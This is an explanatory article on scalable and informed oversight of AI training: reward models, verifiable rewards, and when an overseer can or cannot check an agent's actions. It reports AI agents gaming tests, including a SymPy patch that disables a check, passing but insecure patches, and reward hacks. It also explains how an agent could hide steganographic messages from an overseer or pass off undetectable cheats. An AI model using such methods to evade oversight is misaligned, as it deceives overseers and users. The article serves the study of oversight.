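# Scalable oversight through verification: when an AI system's actions can and cannot be checked

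## What does it mean to check an AI system's action?

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI system accurate training feedback when its work is too costly or too difficult for people to evaluate directly. The term also refers to the methods researchers propose for this problem, many of which use AI systems to help evaluate the work.

The phrase "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems whose running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the designers would judge the robot by roughly how happy its user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on both.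 In this version of the problem, the difficulty is mostly a lack of time. A thorough inspection would show how well the robot had cleaned, but the designers can do only a few of them over a long training run.

Later writers added a harder case. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes tasks too complex for direct human understanding. In such cases, a person may inspect the work for a few hours and still be unable to judge it. The term now tends to refer to the methods of oversight. For example, the wiki entry *Scalable Oversight* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes an approach in which AIs supervise each other.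 All these definitions depend on what it takes to check a single action.

### Training by reward

The agent is the AI system being trained. It responds to a situation x with an action y. For a chatbot, x is the conversation so far and y is the next reply. For a coding agent, x might be a bug report and the code it concerns, and y might be a patch (a set of edits to that code). The overseer, which may be a person, another AI system, or both, gives the action a score r(x, y), called the reward.

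During training, the agent tries many actions, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Group relative policy optimization, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, draws several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more likely. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the agent learns nothing from that group.

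No step of this procedure refers to what the user wants. Let U(x, y) be the true value of action y in situation x, meaning how good it is for the user by the user's own standards, with all its consequences counted. The designers want U to be high, but the algorithm raises r. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way the designers did not want. In another example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a cleaning robot whose reward rises with the amount of bleach it uses might pour bleach down the drain.

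The scores can come from human judgment, but people are slow, so the usual practice is to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. This is called reward learning. People compare two actions for the same situation and say which they prefer. The reward model learns to give each action a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the preference. In the standard formulation, a gap of zero means that either action is equally likely to be preferred, and a gap of 2 means that the higher-scoring one is preferred about 88% of the time. The agent then trains on the reward model's numbers, so a person doesn't have to look at each attempt. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns the first from the user, and the agent works out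 the second by trial. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

For some tasks, a program can compute the score by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes these scores, called verifiable rewards, as coming from task-specific checkers, executors or external tools instead of people or learned reward models. The score is usually 0 or 1 and contains little noise, though 1s may be rare on hard problems. Verifiable rewards apply only where objective verification is possible, and even there they usually capture a narrow notion of quality, so a correct but unreadable program can still score 1.

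Open-ended work falls outside that range, and developers increasingly score it with rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric as a set of explicit criteria for the quality of a response. A language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. A single training run may draw on all of these sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, lists rule-based checkers for logic and code, a model that verifies answers in science and mathematics, a learned reward model that compares open-ended replies with a fixed reference reply, and a rubric judge for research reports.

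### The claim behind an action

A user who receives an action y usually wants to know whether to act on it or ask for something better, not just whether it is acceptable. It helps to treat every action as an implicit claim that it is about the best the agent could do for the user. In terms of U, this means that none of the actions the agent could have found in situation x is worth much more than U(x, y).

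Nobody can observe U directly, so the overseer needs an estimate of it from a trusted predictor. A predictor is trusted if the overseer is willing to act on its honest estimate of how good an action is or what it will cause. The predictor can be an experienced colleague, a panel of experts, an older AI system that its developers have tested at length, or a person working with several such systems.

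Trusting the predictor here means assuming that it reports what it believes and shares the user's aims, so that it estimates U and not something else, such as how impressive the action looks. A trusted predictor can still lack relevant knowledge. For example, an honest reviewer who cares only about the user's interests may not know that a library function the patch relies on mishandles negative numbers.

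The harm from such ignorance depends on what the agent knows. Let B(y) be the reward that the overseer assigns to an action y. According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, if B(y) is an "efficient estimate" of U(y) relative to the agent, then maximizing B is the same as maximizing U from the agent's point of view. Efficient means roughly that the agent cannot predict the estimate's errors, so for every action y it might take, B(y) and U(y) have the same expected value given everything the agent knows.

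A predictor can be badly wrong about individual actions and still meet the condition. If a reviewer's mistakes look random to the agent, the agent has no better plan than to write good patches. But an agent that can tell the reviewer never opens the configuration files can exploit that instead. The informed oversight problem is the difficulty of evaluating an action using everything relevant that the agent knew.

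### Three ways to check a patch

Suppose users report that a program for importing documents from compressed archives fails when file names contain accented letters. A coding agent writes a patch that fixes the fault but also allows a specially crafted archive to write files outside the import folder, where they might overwrite something important. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mentions an importer with this weakness as a case that a functional check cannot catch. The overseer can run automatic tests on the patch, install it and wait for problems to appear, or have a reviewer judge it before installation.

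Tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They take little enough computation to run on every attempt during training, which makes programming well suited to verifiable rewards. The importer patch passes all its tests, but they use only ordinary archives, because the person who wrote them was thinking about accented letters, not attackers.

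*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the true correctness of a solution, r\*(x, y), from the result of the available check, r(x, y), each either 0 or 1. When the check tests a necessary condition, r = 0 is evidence that the solution is wrong. A result of r = 1 means only that the check found none of the failures it tests for, so r\* could still be 0.

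Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often incorrect patches pass a benchmark's tests. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. It counts a patch as correct if it passes the test files that the original developers changed along with their own fix. The researchers took passing patches from three coding tools and ran each project's full set of tests on them; 7.8% failed. They then generated new tests to separate each patch from the human-written fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Not every difference is an error, but of 77 such patches that they examined by hand, 28.6% were certainly incorrect, which extrapolates to about 11% of all the patches that had passed.

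In one example, a geometry routine in SymPy, an algebra library, reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The AI-written patch stopped the false error by switching off the check in the mode where the bug appeared. In that mode, the routine then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary, and no test in the benchmark detected the problem.

The gap is far wider for security. Wu and colleagues built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six leading coding agents, with instructions that never mentioned security. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. Each task was built around a known vulnerability, and the selection favoured hard tasks, so this figure does not estimate how much ordinary AI-written code is insecure.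 It does show that passing a functional test is weak evidence of security. Security was also graded by an automatic test, which replayed an attack on the running program, but the researchers could write that test only because they already knew about the vulnerability.

Waiting for the outcome tests an action on real inputs, not just those a test author thought of, but it can still miss failures. If the patched importer runs for a month without crashing, that doesn't show the patch stops attacks. Ordinary users send ordinary archives, and even a successful attack might write its file without causing a crash.

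A month is also a short time in which to expect someone to notice a faulty security fix. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 26 cases in which developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, released a security fix that proved incomplete or wrong. Most came to light after 50 to 200 days. One fix cleared the wrong variable because of a spelling error, and the mistake lasted 1,564 days. The collection includes only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed. GitHub estimates in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that open-source vulnerabilities typically go 218 weeks before disclosure, but warns that its method probably overstates the figure.

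No amount of ordinary use would reveal some flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The system compares the positions of two pieces of network data by subtracting one position from the other. This works as long as the positions are within about two billion of each other, which they always are in ordinary traffic. But an attacker can send a position far outside that range. The comparison then overflows, and the system runs code that should be unreachable and crashes.

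Waiting to see an action's outcome is also a poor way to produce rewards, because the training algorithm needs a score for each of many attempts and the outcome comes too late, sometimes after the damage is done. When an action's effects take decades, no training run can wait for them, so the score has to reflect what somebody expects to happen.

That is judgment in advance, and it relies on the trusted predictor. A reviewer reading the importer patch can ask what happens if an archive contains a file name that leads out of the folder, which neither the tests nor the quiet month would show. There is good evidence that reviewers catch problems that tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of those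 that passed the benchmark's tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to not fixing the bug. The agents were from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt each, and could not respond to comments.

The estimate of one half already allows for noise in the reviewing, which was considerable. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, without knowing which patches people had written.

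What reviewers find also depends on what they are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them professional software engineers, to review a code change with two planted vulnerabilities. They told participants to assume that all tests passed. Those asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect the vulnerabilities. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to those vulnerabilities, made no significant further difference.

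Some weaknesses escape every available reviewer. FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major service, contained a flaw that appears only when a single frame has 65,536 slices, while real video uses a handful. According to Carlini and colleagues, every human who reviewed the code missed the flaw for 16 years, as did every fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random inputs. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model they were testing, found both this flaw and the one in OpenBSD. A better-informed reviewer, human or machine, can therefore catch problems in advance that earlier reviewers could not.

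Careful human oversight is expensive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that for very powerful models, it will cost too much to apply to every action in training, even if researchers can make it reliable. An increasingly common solution is to have cheaper AI judges score the actions instead. These judges can score far more actions, but they are less accurate than careful human oversight and typically less capable than the agents they score.

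## Why can training reward only what the overseer can verify?

An overseer can base a score only on what it notices about an action. Arbital gives the example of an AI system that generates pictures of cats for users who want no secret messages in them. The system can encode a message in the lowest-order bits of an image, which have almost no visible effect. If the overseer can't tell which pictures carry messages, it has to give pictures with and without them the same score. A high score rewards pictures that carry messages, and a low score gives the system no reason to produce clean ones.

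*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a judge must give the same verdict on any two inputs that look the same to it. Let P(s) be everything the judge perceives of an input s. Any verdict the judge computes from its perceptions has the form g(P(s)) for some function g. If P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)) for every g. Weighing the evidence more carefully or changing the scoring formula changes only g, so it cannot separate the two inputs. A new test or another hour of reading changes P, so it might separate them.

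Actions seldom look identical, but a reviewer who can see that two patches differ in their text may still be unable to tell which is worth more. The reviewer's honest estimate of value is then the same for both. Scores may vary from one reading to the next, but the two patches have the same expected reward.

### What training does with a tie

When two actions earn the same reward, the outcome depends on how readily the agent produces each of them. Take an agent with one adjustable number per action, which the standard softmax formula converts into probabilities. Two actions earn a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. If the agent currently chooses the two with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and its average reward is J, then training by gradient ascent changes log(p₁/p₂) at the rate

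(p₁ − p₂)(1 − J).

The reward reinforces the more common action more often, so that action becomes even more common relative to the other until J reaches 1 and learning stops. If a cheat is easier to find than an honest solution, it will usually be the more common of the two early in training.

A language model is more complicated because its actions share parameters, so a change that favours one action also affects others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this case for verifiable rewards in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They divide the answers that a check accepts into correct ones and wrong ones, which they call "hacks". The training objective is the total probability of acceptance, so a model that always answers correctly scores the same as one that always hacks.

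In this analysis, two terms determine whether the hacks' share of accepted answers grows: hack bias and correctness-to-hack leakage. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with the hacks' share, much as the common action reinforces itself in the simple case. Leakage measures whether the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can be negative, and if it is negative enough, the hacks' share shrinks. In one set of simulations, correctness rose along with reward when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as 50%.

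Rising reward would look like success in all three runs. Moya and colleagues prove that the rest of the training record would not help either. Two worlds could have the same questions, agent and check, but with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. The check's result does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so the records from the two worlds follow the same distribution. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking the loss of correct answers.

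These are worst-case results, which allow any pattern of right and wrong answers consistent with the check. A developer who reads the answers can dismiss many of those patterns as absurd, but the developer's knowledge is then a further check. Moya and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. They tried this on a small language model that they had first trained on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers to a digit-replacement task. The automatic check covered only the last two digits. Ordinary training reached 99.4% acceptance and 2.2% correctness, while auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%. The audits supplied true labels, which an overseer lacks when nobody can judge the work.

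### Whose estimate does the agent maximise?

In *Adequate Oversight* (2016), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two quantities an agent could maximise. One is the overseer's expectation of an action's value, E_B[U(x, y)], and the other is the agent's own expectation, E_A[U(x, y)]. Users would like the agent to maximise E_A because it draws on everything the agent knows, but an honest overseer can reward the agent only according to E_B.

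Suppose a coding agent can write three patches. The agent and the overseer both value the first, a routine patch, at 0.7. The overseer values the second at 0.9 because it looks elegant, but the agent knows it has a security flaw that reduces its value to 0.2. The third uses an unfamiliar method, so the overseer values it at 0.5, although the agent has good grounds to value it at 0.95. Training on the overseer's estimates teaches the agent to submit the flawed patch instead of the best one, so the user gets the security flaw and loses the benefit of what the agent knows. The overseer's score is not an efficient estimate here, because the agent can predict its errors.

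Christiano described the task of closing this gap in *The Informed Oversight Problem*, a blog post from the same year. The aim is to change ordinary training by reward so that the trained agent maximises U "to the best of A's ability", a phrase Saunders quotes from the post in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The overseer may be much smarter than the agent.

An overseer who is smarter than an agent can still misjudge its actions, because the agent may come across a fact about an action that never occurs to the overseer. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) identifies a key assumption behind training an agent on human approval, which is that a smarter overseer, given time to deliberate, can adequately judge a simpler system. This usually holds in chess, where a strong player can rate a beginner's move without hearing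 the beginner's reasons, having already seen whatever the beginner saw. The paper argues that the assumption fails in general, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

Plagiarism is the standard example. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that is trained on human novels and must write an original one. It could copy an existing novel and apply a simple rewriting scheme so that a text search finds no match. A person who compared the two books would spot the copying immediately, but would first have to know which book to compare. In Saunders's version, the agent writes a critical analysis using a library so large that the overseer can examine only a small part of it. If the library holds a million books and the overseer has time to read a hundred chosen at random, the chance of finding the right one is 1 in 10,000. The overseer might be a far better critic than the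 agent and still not know where the text came from, while the agent knows because it chose the source.

Copying is a deliberate choice, but an agent can also gain an advantage over its overseer through training alone. Christiano points out that training adjusts the agent's parameters over many examples, which builds an ability to reason about the world because such reasoning earns reward. The overseer can study the same examples, but it is not guaranteed to learn everything from them that the agent did. His example is an agent that defends a computer network. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence may be an attack.

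Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from the office-cleaning problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where the designers merely lack the time for thorough inspections. In informed oversight, feedback need not be hard to obtain, but even plentiful feedback may be wrong because the system is complex and potentially deceptive.

### The oracle model

Christiano also gave a model in which the agent's and the overseer's effort can be counted exactly. Both can query an oracle O, a black box that takes a string of bits and returns another string of the same length. Apart from one regularity, its answers look random, so neither can predict them by reasoning. In this model, being smarter just means being able to make more queries.

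Given a string x, the agent has to find a string y that is ten times as long, such that O(y) begins with x. Such a y has value U(x, y) = 1, and any other has value 0. There is one exception. Write zxx for a string z followed by two copies of x. The answer y = O(zxx) is forbidden, so

U(x, O(zxx)) = 0.

The oracle's only regularity is that O(O(zxx)) always begins with x. Every forbidden answer y passes the natural check, which is to query the oracle on y and see whether the result begins with x.

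Let x have 20 bits, which makes y 200 bits long. An honest agent has no shortcut, so it tries one y after another. Each has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of working, so the search takes 1,048,576 queries on average. A cheating agent picks any 160-bit string z, makes the single query zxx and hands in the result, which always passes.

The overseer's check also takes one query, but it gives the same result for both answers. To expose the cheat, the overseer needs a z for which O(zxx) = y. There are 2¹⁶⁰ candidates, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, and nothing in y narrows them down. An overseer with a million times the honest agent's budget, roughly 2⁴⁰ queries, could test only one candidate in every 2¹²⁰, so even this huge advantage in ability makes practically no difference.

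The agent knows z and could prove that it misbehaved by writing z down, which the overseer could confirm with a single query. But the reward gives the agent no incentive to reveal z, and getting an agent to explain its actions truthfully is a separate problem.

Reasoning about probabilities doesn't help the overseer either, because training does not draw passing answers at random. About 2¹⁸⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible answers pass the check by chance, and at most 2¹⁶⁰ are forbidden. A randomly drawn passing answer would therefore be forbidden only about once in a million times, which would justify a score close to 1. But an agent that can make a thousand queries per attempt will find an honest answer in only about one attempt in a thousand, while cheating works every time. Once cheating is common, a well-informed overseer should expect any passing answer to be worthless and lower its score. Honest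 search then gets no reward, which is the same problem as in the cat pictures example.

Saunders proposes making the penalty for a detected fault inversely proportional to the chance of detecting it. But if the overseer tests one random z per answer, the penalty would have to be more than 10⁴⁸ times the reward.

The model proves that an overseer can be far more capable than an agent and still be unable to reward what the overseer wants, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real tasks. Christiano built the regularity into the oracle to produce this result, and most real problems have structure that a clever overseer can use. The cat pictures are less contrived, because ordinary encryption can produce the same situation. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the system that makes the pictures hides a message to an outsider, encrypted with the outsider's public key. The overseer knows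 the public key but not the private one, so the message looks like the random noise in an honest picture. Greater intelligence won't help the overseer unless it can break the encryption.

### Is reward the main teacher?

All of this assumes that the agent learns its behaviour mainly from reward. Modern agents begin as language models that have already learned a great deal from text, possibly including how to tell good actions from bad ones where the overseer cannot.

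Research on weak-to-strong generalization supports this possibility. In these experiments, researchers train a strong pre-trained model on labels from a weaker one, and the strong model often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a mathematical model of the effect. Let d be the distance between the student's parameters and the true concept. If pre-training has already brought the student close enough to the truth, then training on the weak labels pulls it closer with a strength of at least

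μd² − φd,

where μ is a positive constant that depends on the task and φ is a bound on the supervisor's systematic bias. This is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ. Beyond that point, the supervisor's bias can cancel the pull, so the student improves at first and then stalls. Without pre-training, a student in this model fails even with correct labels. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of partly trained versions of two families of language models, and the effect emerged only as pre-training progressed.

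So an agent's competence can exceed its overseer's. The evidence is weaker on cheating, because these students imitate fixed labels, whereas an agent trained with reward tries out actions and keeps the ones its supervisor overrates. Still, although reward cannot teach a distinction that the overseer cannot make, the agent may make it anyway because of its earlier training. If it does, the reward neither produced the resulting good behaviour nor protects it, so an easier cheat that scores equally well can replace it.

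*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two leading options when human approval is a poor guide. Developers could improve the reward, or they could rely on this kind of transfer, training agents on tasks that people can judge and counting on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't. Transfer is hard to rely on because nobody can directly measure how well the skill carried over, so developers would have to predict it.

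### Does the search find the cheat?

The argument also depends on the agent trying the cheat at some point during training. A fault that the overseer cannot detect does no harm if the agent never produces it.

Evidence is mixed on how far reinforcement learning searches. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 set of practical lessons from training language models, compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. The original model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the original had failed to solve. *What Broke & Why* concludes that training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, but warns that 30 problems are few and that it tested only one training recipe. Longer training on more varied tasks might add new abilities.

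*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for an agent that works through a task over several steps. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best in sixteen. But with only sixteen attempts, this comparison would count something the original model did once in several hundred attempts as new, and a training run can easily include that many attempts.

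The disagreement matters less for cheating, because a cheat can be easy to find. The cheat in the oracle model takes one query, and copying a book is easier than writing one. Training that only makes existing behaviour more frequent can still turn a rare shortcut into a habit, provided the untrained model occasionally takes it. The stronger search that KARL reports would add cheats the model had never tried. The overseer would be protected if the fault were harder to find than an honest way to succeed, as some faults surely are. For example, finding an obscure flaw in a reviewer's judgment may take more work than writing a decent patch.

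The agent also does not have to intend any deception. Reasoning about an unrelated subject might happen to lead to answers that the overseer overrates, and training would reinforce that reasoning because the answers score well. The overseer could not detect this by looking for signs of deceptive intent, because there would be none.

Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar process to shape AI-written research. Training on human feedback makes research look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that 10% of an agent's reports contain an error that reviewers notice and another 1% contain one that they miss. If training eliminates only the errors that reviewers notice, the share of reports with errors falls from 11% to 1%, but reviewers can't catch any of the errors that remain, and their failure to find any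 would look like proof of quality. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training should have this effect but do not measure how strong it is. Experiments on reward hacking provide more direct evidence of its strength.

### Could the overseer simply refuse what it does not understand?

A cautious overseer could give a low score to any action whose benefits it cannot foresee. The overseer's understanding would then limit how well the agent could perform, but the agent would presumably be safe.

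Christiano has two objections to a rule against actions that the overseer doesn't understand. The first is that it would exclude a great deal of useful work. Many actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he suspects that intelligent behaviour depends heavily on such hidden regularities. A stronger overseer might eventually understand the actions excluded today, but by then the agent would have found more sophisticated ones. The second objection is that the rule has no clear meaning, because the overseer foresees only some of the consequences of any action.

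An overseer that relies on experience and approves of whatever has worked well before, as people constantly do, still faces the original problem, because an action may only appear to have worked. If an attempt to defend a network happens to confuse the attack detector, the record will show no attack, and the overseer will encourage similar attempts. The overseer could make this mistake with its own ideas too, but it is much more likely to make it with actions that a powerful search has selected for looking good.

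Christiano therefore argues that an aligned system may need a solution to informed oversight to be efficient, meaning roughly as capable as a system built with the same resources by developers who ignored alignment. Those developers can train on measured results and benefit from whatever the system learns. An agent trained on its overseer's approval has no incentive to use knowledge that the overseer cannot confirm, so it falls behind unless the overseer can also access that knowledge. Developers could instead train the agent to imitate a capable overseer, but Christiano doubts that this would be competitive unless reinforcement learning adds nothing. Even then, he thinks they would need informed oversight to tell whether the agent's internal reasoning was safe.

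The argument is uncertain because it depends on how much useful knowledge is beyond the overseer's reach, and on whether good behaviour learned elsewhere can carry over to cases the overseer can't verify. Christiano later added a note to the 2016 post saying that he no longer thought this problem was the most serious one.

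## What makes the claim behind an action checkable?

An overseer that cannot judge an action alone may be able to judge it with information from the agent, depending on the kind of claim behind the action. Arbital's entry on informed oversight illustrates this with four small cases.

Suppose an agent fills in only some of the empty cells in a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. Its entries are good if they belong to at least one complete solution. Even if the overseer is the better player, most of the solutions it finds will disagree with the agent's entries, and that doesn't show the entries are wrong. A computer could settle the question for a newspaper puzzle by brute force, but for grids with 100 rows and 100 columns, no known method quickly decides in every case whether a partial solution can be completed. If the agent provides a full solution, though, the overseer only has to confirm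 that it matches the clues and the agent's entries, and that no symbol repeats in any row, column or box. Extra information that makes a claim quick to check, like this full solution, is called a certificate.

Two other cases use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Arbital's example is SHA-256, which turns any string of bits into a 256-bit output almost instantly. No one knows a much better way to find an input that produces a given output than trying inputs one by one.

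Suppose the agent has to produce a string y that equals O(111x) for some 100-bit string x, where O is the function and 111x is three 1s followed by x. An overseer who sees only y might have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ values of x, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. If the agent reveals its x, the overseer computes O(111x) once and compares the result with y.

The reversed task requires that y not equal O(111x) for any x of 100 bits or fewer. The intended method is to toss a coin 256 times, which produces a forbidden string with a probability of only about 1 in 2¹⁵⁵. But the agent could pick a short x and submit O(111x), which looks just as random. Anyone who knew x could expose this with one computation. There is no comparable check to show that y is allowed, because the overseer would have to rule out every short x. A record of the coin tosses wouldn't help, since the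 agent could present the bits of a forbidden string as the results.

The earlier example of cat pictures that must not contain hidden messages has the same structure. A key that decodes a message from a picture proves that the picture contains one, as long as the key is much shorter than the message. With a long enough key, anyone could "decode" any message from any picture. No short proof shows that a picture has no hidden message. Cryptographers have proved that if one-way functions exist, a sender who can draw samples of ordinary pictures can hide messages in a way that no efficient test detects.

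### Proving good and proving bad

For the Sudoku entries and the string that must have the form O(111x), the overseer can choose to reward only actions that come with a valid certificate. An agent with a good action then gains by revealing its certificate, and bad actions have none to reveal. A comment under the Arbital entry makes this point. This rule leaves some good actions unrewarded, such as a correct string y that the agent copied from someone else's list without learning x.

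No such rule works for the pictures or the string that must avoid that form. The overseer could promise to punish any action that someone proves to be bad, but the agent may be the only one who holds the proof, and it would be punished for revealing it. The overseer learns nothing from the agent's silence, because good and bad agents both stay silent.

Computer scientists have names for the two kinds of question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Quickly means in polynomial time, so that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. Let V(y, w) = 1 if w passes the check for action y, and 0 otherwise. In the NP cases,

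y is good if V(y, w) = 1 for some short w,

while in the coNP cases,

y is good if V(y, w) = 0 for every short w.

A single w settles the first question in the agent's favour, but the second requires a statement about every w at once.

It is widely believed, but not proved, that coNP questions lack short proofs of "yes". A proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P, the class of questions a computer can answer quickly without help, differs from NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971. If P and NP were equal, the overseer could find certificates itself and one-way functions would not exist. Basu and Sabin (2026) warn in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that a solution could put bank transactions and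 nuclear secrets at risk.

These classes describe the hardest large cases, so a particular claim may be much easier to check. For example, an overseer can confirm that none of ten employees is under 18 by reading ten birth dates. Some claims with no known short certificate also become checkable if the overseer can ask a series of questions, as in the interactive proofs discussed in a later section.

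The claim that an action is about the best the agent could do resembles the coNP cases, since it concerns every alternative. Suppose an agent plans a 200-kilometre delivery route with 40 stops. The route proves that a van can make the deliveries in that distance. In general, nobody knows a short proof that no shorter route exists, though a single shorter route would refute the claim. Training partly avoids this problem by comparing attempts, because a shorter route shows that an earlier one was not the best. But if every attempt misses the same shortcut, the comparison will not reveal it.

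Arbital mentions one way to prevent hidden messages in the agent's cat pictures, which is to have the agent generate its action in a provably random manner. For example, the overseer could supply random bits and a trusted picture-making program, and require the agent to submit exactly what the program makes from those bits. The overseer can rerun the program and compare the results, so the agent can't add a message undetected. The overseer then has to check only one computation instead of ruling out every possible hidden message. Arbital doubts that the idea extends to very different problems. It works for cat pictures because a random choice among them is good enough for the user, which is almost never true of patches.

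The overseer sometimes has to obtain the evidence against an action. One option, considered in a comment on Arbital, is to reward the agent for information as well as for the action's value. But the agent also chooses the action, so it would favour actions that give it a lot to reveal. For example, a coding agent might put an unusual flaw in a patch to collect the reward for reporting it.

### When considerations point both ways

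Most practical decisions fit neither pattern. Suppose the coding agent proposes replacing the faulty archive importer with another company's library. The library handles accented letters and more file formats, and would leave the user with less code to maintain. But it is slower on large archives, and the company might abandon it or change the licence. According to the comment on Arbital, realistic settings are likely to have many arguments on both sides like this.

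Some of these considerations have short proofs. For example, a timing test can show that the library takes twice as long on large archives. But proving a single advantage or drawback doesn't settle whether the user should adopt the library, which also depends on how often people import large archives and what the saved maintenance is worth.

An agent can mislead the overseer using only true statements. If it lists four benefits worth 2 units each and omits a drawback of 10 units, the proposal looks worth 8 when its real value is −2. The overseer could verify every item on the list and still approve the proposal. To rely on the total, the overseer also needs to know that the list omits nothing important, which is a claim about everything the agent did not mention. Even a critic who points out the missing drawback cannot prove that it should count for 10 units rather than 5. A rubric can fix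 the criteria and their weights in advance, but somebody has to choose them.

### The conditions for checkability

A checkable claim must be precise and have a certificate that the overseer can process. The overseer must also be able to access the facts the certificate refers to with the resources it has, and the agent must have a reason to reveal the certificate. If any one of these conditions isn't met, the check can fail.

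A claim must be precise before a certificate can establish it. If an agent claims only that its importer is "faster", it can support the claim with timings for small archives, even if the user mostly imports large ones. Precision is hard to achieve even in mathematics. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

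Evidence is useful only if the overseer can process it. FFmpeg's source code was public for the 16 years that reviewers missed its flaw. The code contained everything they needed, but they would have had to work out what happens to a frame with 65,536 slices. A video that made FFmpeg crash would have made the flaw far easier to verify, because anyone could have played it.

To check a claim, an overseer must be able to look up whatever the evidence for it refers to. Anyone can check a Sudoku solution against the clues printed on the page. But suppose an agent deletes a function, claims that no other program in the company uses it, and attaches search results that show no uses. An overseer without access to all of the company's code can't tell whether the search covered everything. Likewise, a reader can check the arithmetic in a laboratory report without being able to confirm that anyone took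 the measurements.

A check that would work in principle can require more resources than the overseer has. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic had produced 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and asked Buzzard to examine them. Buzzard, whose own computer ran out of memory, declined to make any claims about the work until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Training multiplies the resources needed because the overseer may have to repeat the check for every attempt.

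Finally, the agent needs a reason to give the overseer the certificate. In Christiano's oracle model, the string z is evidence of cheating that meets all the other conditions, but the overseer never sees it because the agent gains nothing by revealing it.

### A proof that no person has read

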